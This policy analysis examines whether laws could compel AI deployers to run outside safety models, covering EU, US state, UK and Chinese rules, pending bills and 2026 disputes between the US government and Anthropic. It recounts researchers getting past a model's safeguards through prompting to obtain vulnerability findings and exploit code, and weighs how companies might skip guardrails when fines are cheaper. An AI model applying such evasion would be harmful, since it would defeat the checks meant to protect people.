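Some operators don't rent computing power from a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues note that Meta, for example, provides its computing power mainly to itself. They want their rules to cover such companies, so that an AI developer can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. But such a company would have to shut down its own product to withhold service. It would also have physical access to the machines that produce the attestations. An outside body could collect the attestations instead, though it would still have to trust the company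 to declare all its servers.

Even a criminal gang could buy an eight-chip server for a few hundred thousand dollars, which a successful extortion business could afford. It could then run its AI system without needing a cloud provider's agreement.

A cloud provider may own part of a customer even when the two are separate companies. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google was also an investor. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it. A cloud company that cut off one of these developers over a missing safety model would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment, so it would probably find it much easier to be strict with the billing firm.

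Cloud companies may also be too strict with their competitors. Google sells its own models and rents chips to other developers, so it could use a safety requirement to delay a rival's product. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it covers only very large providers and customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A guardrail rule for inference would have to cover customers with a single server, so that reasoning would not apply to it. An independent body would therefore need to decide which guardrails qualify and hear appeals from customers whose provider had cut them off.

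Chinese hardware is even harder to cover. Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has 128 GB of memory, so eight of them can easily hold the trillion-parameter model. A provider that used these chips would not depend on American export licenses, and Huawei would control the keys behind any attestation. China could impose its own guardrail requirement, but it might not approve a safety model that Canada and Germany had paid for.

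Stricter controls on American chips could also send more customers to Huawei. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims, but a mandatory location check or remote cutoff would give foreign buyers real grounds for the same complaint.

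## Can the law require companies to use a safety model?

Legislators who want companies to use a safety model can write the law in three main ways. They can require a company to manage the risks of its AI and let it choose the means. They can name a technology that it must use. Or they can forbid it to release or run a system until somebody approves the system. The main AI laws of the European Union, the United States, Britain and China do not require a deployer such as the billing firm to put its agent under another organization's safety model. Some of these laws come closer to requiring it than others, as do a few bills in the US Congress.

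### A duty to manage risk

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties of this kind on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test such a model, including by deliberately attacking it, and must also reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply.

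The Act doesn't specify how to reduce the risks. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and Bengio chaired the group that drafted its measures on technical risk mitigation. The Code's examples include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, safety tools for other organizations to use, and techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. Scientist AI could count as any of these, but a developer may choose different measures, and signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

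Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission's evaluation of a model raises serious concern, it can also ask the developer to take measures against the risk, or to restrict or recall the model. These requests are probably the closest the Act comes to imposing a guardrail, since a developer that refused one could be fined. But a developer that had to add a guardrail might well build its own instead of using LawZero's.

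The billing firm has none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Teaching an agent to read invoices would take far less. A separate part of the Act covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Deployers in these areas must follow the supplier's instructions, so a supplier could make a guardrail a legal duty for its customers by including it in those instructions. But medical billing is not obviously on the high-risk list, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of these rules, until December 2027 at the latest.

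The Act is more lenient with open models, up to a point. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source license is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. An efficient model can easily stay below the threshold for that. Training takes roughly six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter that the model uses on that token. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, and its developer trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The total is about

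6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations,

which is less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, but that takes a separate decision.

### State laws in the US

Three US states have passed laws that also leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the states' preference for transparency over liability partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and control catastrophic risks.

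California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that promised in its framework to run an outside guardrail would break the law by quietly switching it off. But it could revise the framework if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. A published promise is more binding than a customer's setting in a cloud console, but the company still writes the promise and can withdraw it.

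New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion.

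Suppose the developer at the threshold spends half its revenue on computing. A guardrail that added 1 percent to that spending would cost $2.5 million a year, so paying a single fine would be cheaper than running the guardrail. Bad publicity and larger fines for repeated violations would reduce the savings from skipping it.

The state laws also concern much larger disasters than the billing firm's. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The hypothetical leak of patient records would cause $10 million in harm. If the same fault in one model caused such leaks at 200 firms, the harm would total $2 billion, but a court might well treat them as 200 separate incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal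 draft from June 2026, leaves out the words "single incident". That change would make it easier to count many small failures of one widely used model as a catastrophe.

Illinois requires more outside checks than the other two states. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor might discover that a developer had stopped using a promised guardrail, but possibly months after an agent had caused damage.

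### A law that names the technology

The closest precedent for a compulsory safety model is Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which is not about agents. It lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order social media, messaging and search companies to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material and remove it quickly. The technology may come from another organization. These orders can cover private messages, but orders against terrorist material can cover only what users post publicly.

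The procedure is slow by design:

1. Ofcom obtains a report on the service from an expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person".
2. It sends the company a warning that describes the technology it has in mind, and the company can object.
3. Ofcom decides whether the order is necessary and proportionate. Among other things, it has to consider privacy and freedom of expression.
4. If it goes ahead, the order can last up to 36 months. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

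A company that disobeys can face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also order a company to make its best efforts to develop or find a suitable technology, which helps if no product on the market works well enough.

Before a product can be accredited, a government minister must approve minimum standards of accuracy on Ofcom's advice, and Ofcom, or a body it appoints, must certify that the product meets them. In December 2024, Ofcom began consulting on whether certification should rest only on an audit of the product's development and testing or also include independent performance tests. At the start of 2026, Ofcom still could not use its power to order scanning because the government had not published the standards.

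Messaging companies have fought Ofcom's power to order message scanning since before it became law. Signal threatened to leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, which prevents even Signal from reading its users' messages. Ministers responded in 2023 that Ofcom would use the power only where scanning was technically feasible. A guardrail for agents would raise the same problem wherever a host had promised its customers not to read their data.

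Certifying a guardrail would be harder than certifying a program that looks for known images. Suppose the law allowed a false-positive rate of at most 0.05 percent. If a guardrail's true rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* harmless test cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls below 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so to show that it meets the limit, the guardrail would have to handle about 6,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. To show in the same way that it misses at most 1 percent of dangerous actions, it would have to catch all of about 300 dangerous cases.

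Those numbers are manageable, but they apply only if the test cases resemble what the guardrail will face in use. A certificate based on tests with software companies' agents might therefore be of little use to a hospital. Attackers would also adapt to whichever product the regulator had certified, while a fixed set of test cases would stay the same.

### China's filters and tests

China already has mandatory tests for generative AI. Its interim rules of August 2023 apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies that find illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm with the internet regulator.

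A technical document of February 2024 specified that the assessment needed a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and two sets of at least 500 test questions each. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 percent of those in the other, which covered sensitive subjects it was supposed to discuss. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

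The limit on refusals would be useful in any guardrail law. Without one, a company could pass by refusing almost everything, and its customers would look for a way around the filter. But a 5 percent error rate would be too high for agents, which may take hundreds of actions in a single task.

These rules specify methods and required scores, but a company can build the filter itself. They also concern the text and images that a service shows the public, many of them politically sensitive. An agent could pass such a test and still be unsafe to connect to patient records. The 2023 rules exempt organizations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they apparently would not cover a Chinese billing firm whose agent worked only on internal files.

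### Should a law name a technology?

The main advantage of requiring a specific product is certainty. A hospital with no AI experts can install an approved product more easily than it can work out what "appropriate" risk reduction requires. An inspector can check whether the product is running, which is simpler than judging a long framework. A guaranteed market would also give organizations such as LawZero a reason to invest in products that deployers would not otherwise buy.

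But a technology named in a law can become obsolete before the law changes. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He would rather have verifiers compete and be held accountable for real-world results. Fathom has an interest in that solution, but the worry about obsolete rules is reasonable. A company that has bought the approved product also has little reason to buy a better one unless the regulator approves that too.

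Aviation has a precedent for a legally required safety system that has worked quite well. In 1986, an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The next year, the US Congress required large passenger aircraft to carry TCAS II, a system that detects nearby planes and tells pilots to climb or descend. Several manufacturers can sell the equipment because they build it to a common standard.

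Regulators took longer to settle whether pilots had to follow the device. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS in such a conflict. A law requiring companies to install a safety model would also have to specify how much authority the model has, including what happens when a manager disagrees with its verdict.

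The updates were even slower. Engineers completed a revised TCAS standard in 2008, but the European Union didn't require it on older airliners until December 2015. That delay may be acceptable for aircraft, which change slowly. But if the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish kept doubling every seven months, it would double about a dozen times in the same period.

Legislators can reduce this problem by naming a function in the statute and leaving the accuracy standard to a regulator, who can revise it more quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, names such a function. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, but could choose the method. The bill would strengthen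 execution, but somebody would still have to notice the danger and decide to use the switch.

An equivalent law for safety models might require a check that is independent of the agent's developer, runs before each risky action and meets a minimum accuracy on recent test cases. Several organizations could then offer such checks, which would reduce the risk that one flaw disabled all of them. But a regulator would have to retest every product often and would need access to the latest agents.

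### Approval before release

Three bills in the US Congress, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and when a developer needs permission.

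| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Bill introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates the model? | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Is approval always necessary before release? | No | Yes | No, but the model must meet federal standards |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

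Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, is the only one of these proposals with a full licensing system. It would in effect give a legal basis to the informal government approval of frontier releases, which the Center for American Progress describes as an established practice by July 2026. A license could be a good way to impose a safety model if the regulator could attach conditions to it. For example, the regulator might let a developer offer a model to business customers only through servers that ran an approved guardrail. The developer would then have to impose the guardrail on the billing firm, whether or not the firm wanted it.

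Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the billing firm's agent leaked records because of a fault in the model, the patients might be able to sue the developer, which would give the developer a reason to require its customers to use guardrails. The draft also lets CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". An automated guardrail might support such oversight, but would probably not satisfy the requirement alone.

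The bill's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a floor that states can build on. A state could therefore add a requirement for deployers that Congress had left out.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public description, although its sponsors have since revised it. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) names Republican Jay Obernolte as its sponsor. Democrat Lori Trahan worked on it with him and now leads the revised version, which he has not formally co-sponsored.

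According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must publish a framework and have an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier, who can look at unredacted records at any time.

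The verifier assesses whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A verifier could therefore pass a very useful model that has no guardrail, even if adding one would have made the model considerably safer with little downside.

If the verifier decides that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can also challenge the order in a federal court in Washington.

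Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary could presumably make the use of an outside safety model one of them, and the developer would then have to install it or keep its own model switched off. This is the bill's most likely route to a compulsory guardrail, but it would be available only in an emergency. An agent copying patient records would not qualify unless it threatened 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Even 72 hours is far too long to stop an action that takes seconds, so the order could prevent only later harm.

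The July version would have barred states from setting their own catastrophic-risk rules for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports. The June draft could have had a similar effect on the three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But the July bill expressly preserved state rules on how deployers and users employ AI, so Illinois, for example, could still have required hospitals and their billing firms to run a guardrail. Federal preemption, which dominated the argument over these bills, was therefore less of an obstacle to requiring a guardrail than to setting stricter rules for developers.

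### Who would do the approving?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's plan for assessments before release would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry them out. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

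A government can examine every frontier model but not every agent that people build with one. As a rough calculation, if five labs each produced six new or heavily modified models a year, and each evaluation took one team six weeks, four teams could do the work. Spending six weeks on each of the 9,700 organizations that Cen and colleagues found in the AI supply chain would take more than 1,100 teams. For agents, a government might do better to approve a few guardrails and require deployers to prove that they are using one, for instance by attestation.

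The FRONTIER Act may not provide enough staff even for the smaller job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text gives the main duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but establishes the office in a single line of the definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks and set up licensing for verifiers.

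Under the SAFE AI Act, the power to halt dangerous models would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in that time, so standards written for today's agents might need revision before they took effect.

An evaluation before release also can't cover everything that matters. The evaluators would test the model, perhaps with some typical tools, but months later the billing firm would connect it to a particular database and give it a badly specified goal. A safety model could judge that agent's commands as it issued them, but only if the approval required a safety model to keep running after release.

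### What disobedience would cost

The same violation could bring a trivial penalty under one law and a ruinous one under another. The last column assumes that a company with $5 billion in annual revenue commits its first violation, that the violation lasts 100 days, and that a court applying the state laws counts it as a single violation.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | For the example company |
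|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $150 million |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater | $500 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | $100 million |
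| FRONTIER Act (July version), emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | $1 billion |

The daily fines in the FRONTIER Act are the better model for a guardrail requirement, because the total keeps growing for as long as the guardrail is off. Willful violations of an emergency order would also be crimes, so executives could not treat the fine purely as a business expense. But even a very large fine works only if the regulator learns of the violation. If a company expected inspectors to catch one violation in 200, a $100 million fine would have an expected cost of $500,000, less than the $2.5 million cost of the guardrail.

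### The limits of jurisdiction

A country can apply its law to a foreign company most easily when the company wants to do business there. The EU AI Act covers developers that sell models in the EU, wherever the developers are based, and it can cover foreign deployers if people in the EU use their systems' output. A company such as OpenAI has too many European customers to ignore the Act. If a foreign service breaks China's 2023 rules, the authorities can ask other institutions to take technical measures against it.

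A law is much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or money in the country. In October 2025, Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court and refused to pay. British courts can order internet companies to block a website in such cases, but that would not stop a gang running a downloaded model on its own server, because there would be no website to block.

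Companies can also change a product in only one country. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud storage to new users in Britain, but kept it elsewhere, after the government reportedly demanded access to encrypted data. A developer could respond to a guardrail law the same way, by running the safety model only for British customers. An agent in another country could still break into a British hospital's computers without a safety model checking its commands.

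## What did the 2026 clashes between the US government and AI companies show?

In June 2026, the US government forced two of the strongest AI models offline within hours, although no US statute required developers to get approval before releasing a model. Both models belonged to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's limits on military use of Claude. Neither dispute involved another organization's safety model, so they are only analogies for LawZero's problem. They are relevant to two conditions that the builder of a safety model can't create alone: someone must have the authority to stop a system, and the system must have no substitute.

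### The order of June 12

On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on vetting frontier models. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its new model was a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide. The developer could then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government would help select. The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing.

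Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Fable, the version with extra safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos went only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards through prompting. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

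At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter put both models under export controls for every location outside the United States and for foreign persons inside it. The controls covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

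Mythos returned first, on June 26, although it had the weaker safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes a letter in which Lutnick found the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners". The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the administration had approved each one. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), even though Sol did not cross the company's threshold for critical cyber risk.

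Lutnick withdrew the export controls on June 30. They had kept the models offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1, and OpenAI opened Sol to the public on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI did the evaluation and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Mythos remained available only to approved American organizations, about 100 of them in July.

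### The trusted partner list

The companies may not have regained control over who gets early access to their models. On July 17, CNBC reported that a government program called Gold Eagle would decide this. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the government now had to approve the access lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak program. The White House denied this, and an official quoted by Quartz said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

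Both accounts could be true in a sense. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit Sol, but the Center for American Progress is certain that the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. It is hard to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down a rival's best product. The government could likewise ask companies to install a safety model, and they might well agree. But no statute would require them to keep it, so a company that complied only out of fear could stop when the administration changed or lost interest.

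OpenAI objected to limited access as a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more positive about the review, calling it a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

People outside the administration were unsure who was on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. In September, the US government asked companies to withhold models from British testers. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, so shutting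 out British testers would remove an independent check on the kind of safeguard that Anthropic and Commerce had disagreed about.

### One company controlled every copy

The Commerce Department could stop Fable with a single letter because Anthropic hosted the model and controlled every copy in service. Fable's users had no copy to run elsewhere, whereas Unit 8200 could move its archive to another provider when Microsoft cut it off. As an American company, Anthropic also risked penalties under US law if it ignored the letter.

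The cutoff was therefore close to perfect in reach and execution, but it was crude, because Americans lost the model too even though the order was about foreigners. A company that had already verified its customers' nationality could have cut off fewer people. The deadline was also too short for customers to prepare. If the billing firm's agent had been running on Fable, it would have stopped on a Friday evening, perhaps halfway through a job, and somebody would have had to switch it to one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed online.

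Those older models were also available to attackers. Anthropic reports that many models less capable than Fable, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. It also reports that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

In July, Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which Quartz describes as closing in on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beating both on at least one benchmark. The Commerce Department can't shut down a Chinese company's model by writing to its chief executive. Each cutoff of an American model also gives customers a reason to look for an alternative. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the June order risked convincing foreign governments and companies not to rely on American AI. If they stop relying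 on it, the next cutoff will affect fewer of them.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

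Whether the law allows this depends on what a user of a hosted model receives. US rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export to the foreigner's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the rule covers Fable, because a user sends a prompt and receives text but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and its 2009 opinion on cloud computing supports the same reading.

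Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through its answers, giving them access looks more like transferring technology. But the essay points out that engineers can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude finished programs.

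The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter restricted foreigners from every country. It didn't explain how the models could be used for military intelligence.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, found the legal basis at least plausible. An individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop such answers. On this theory, the ban's legality depends partly on the error rate of a safety model.

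The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. That ended the emergency but left the order's legality unsettled, so a future administration could try the same thing.

### Criteria, appeal and evidence

When Commerce acted, the agencies had seven weeks left to finish the framework Trump had ordered. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. The agencies finished the framework in August, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The capability tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but an official said this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it.

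Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it. But Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework covers. A small developer can't prepare for a limit it doesn't know about. LawZero would have the same difficulty if it wanted to set Scientist AI's threshold, α, to match what the government considers acceptable risk.

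Anthropic also had no clear way to appeal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible way around the safeguards. The June 2 executive order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. The export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger must argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In practice, Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

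Without published criteria, it is hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, whose department Anthropic was suing, celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, with no law or process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute with a fair and transparent process, which several bills in Congress would provide.

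The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Rozenshtein summarizes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get dangerous cyber abilities out of Fable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, found no risks that other public models didn't already present. By the end of June, Sacks sounded less sure of restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports his warning that limiting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for beating China.

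Amazon's report was the closest thing to outside detection in the episode, but it came from human researchers and showed only that the safeguards could fail. Commerce also needed to know how much danger Fable added by being online. Scientist AI's decision rule makes this comparison. Suppose a predictor put the chance of a serious cyberattack in the next month at 2 percent with Fable online and 1.9 percent with it offline, because attackers could use other models instead. The difference in log-odds would be about 0.05, far below an α of 2. If the chance without Fable were 0.1 percent, the rule would favour a cutoff. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that any model can make such forecasts reliably. Still, a regulator that had to write down both numbers would find it harder to overlook the other models attackers could use.

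A safety model helped end the ban, though it was Anthropic's own. The company worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which its ban had treated as inadequate.

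This is the nearest the US government has come to making a company install a particular guardrail, and it did so without a rule that would apply to the next developer. Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards, with four measures:

- how much the technique adds to what existing tools can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
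- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same. Commerce could announce in advance which score would justify a cutoff. However, Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI models, so a government would be wise to have someone else check the scale.

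### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

In the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the one trying to impose restrictions. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, Hegseth directed his department in January 2026 to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

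Trump responded by ordering the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). In early March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in his department's systems a supply chain risk. This designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts.

The government's main argument is that a company shouldn't decide how the military operates. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic prohibited. That makes Anthropic's demand look harmless, but it also helps the Pentagon's case, because it means the dispute was mostly about who sets the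 limits. A commander has reason to worry about software whose supplier might object to an operation.

Anthropic argued in court that the government was punishing it for disagreeing, and that every federal contractor with unpopular views was at risk. Lawfare accepted that Claude raises some real concerns about supplier reliability. But it argued that the designation went further than the statute allows and that Hegseth's public statements had weakened his case.

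The Pentagon used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they have reached opposite results.

| | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Federal trial court in San Francisco |
| First ruling | April 8: refused to pause the designation | March 26: preliminary injunction for Anthropic |
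| Latest ruling | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 | August: found the designation unlawful |
| Next step | Anthropic was considering further review | Observers expected the government to appeal |

MeriTalk reports that in April, the judges in Washington weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. In September, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the law. The August ruling in San Francisco was based on free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic's victory there doesn't help it much with the Pentagon while the other designation remains in effect.

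In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticizes the September ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*, the Justice Department had tried to reassure the San Francisco court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and that the designation before that court would not even stop them from using it as a general tool to write software for military systems.

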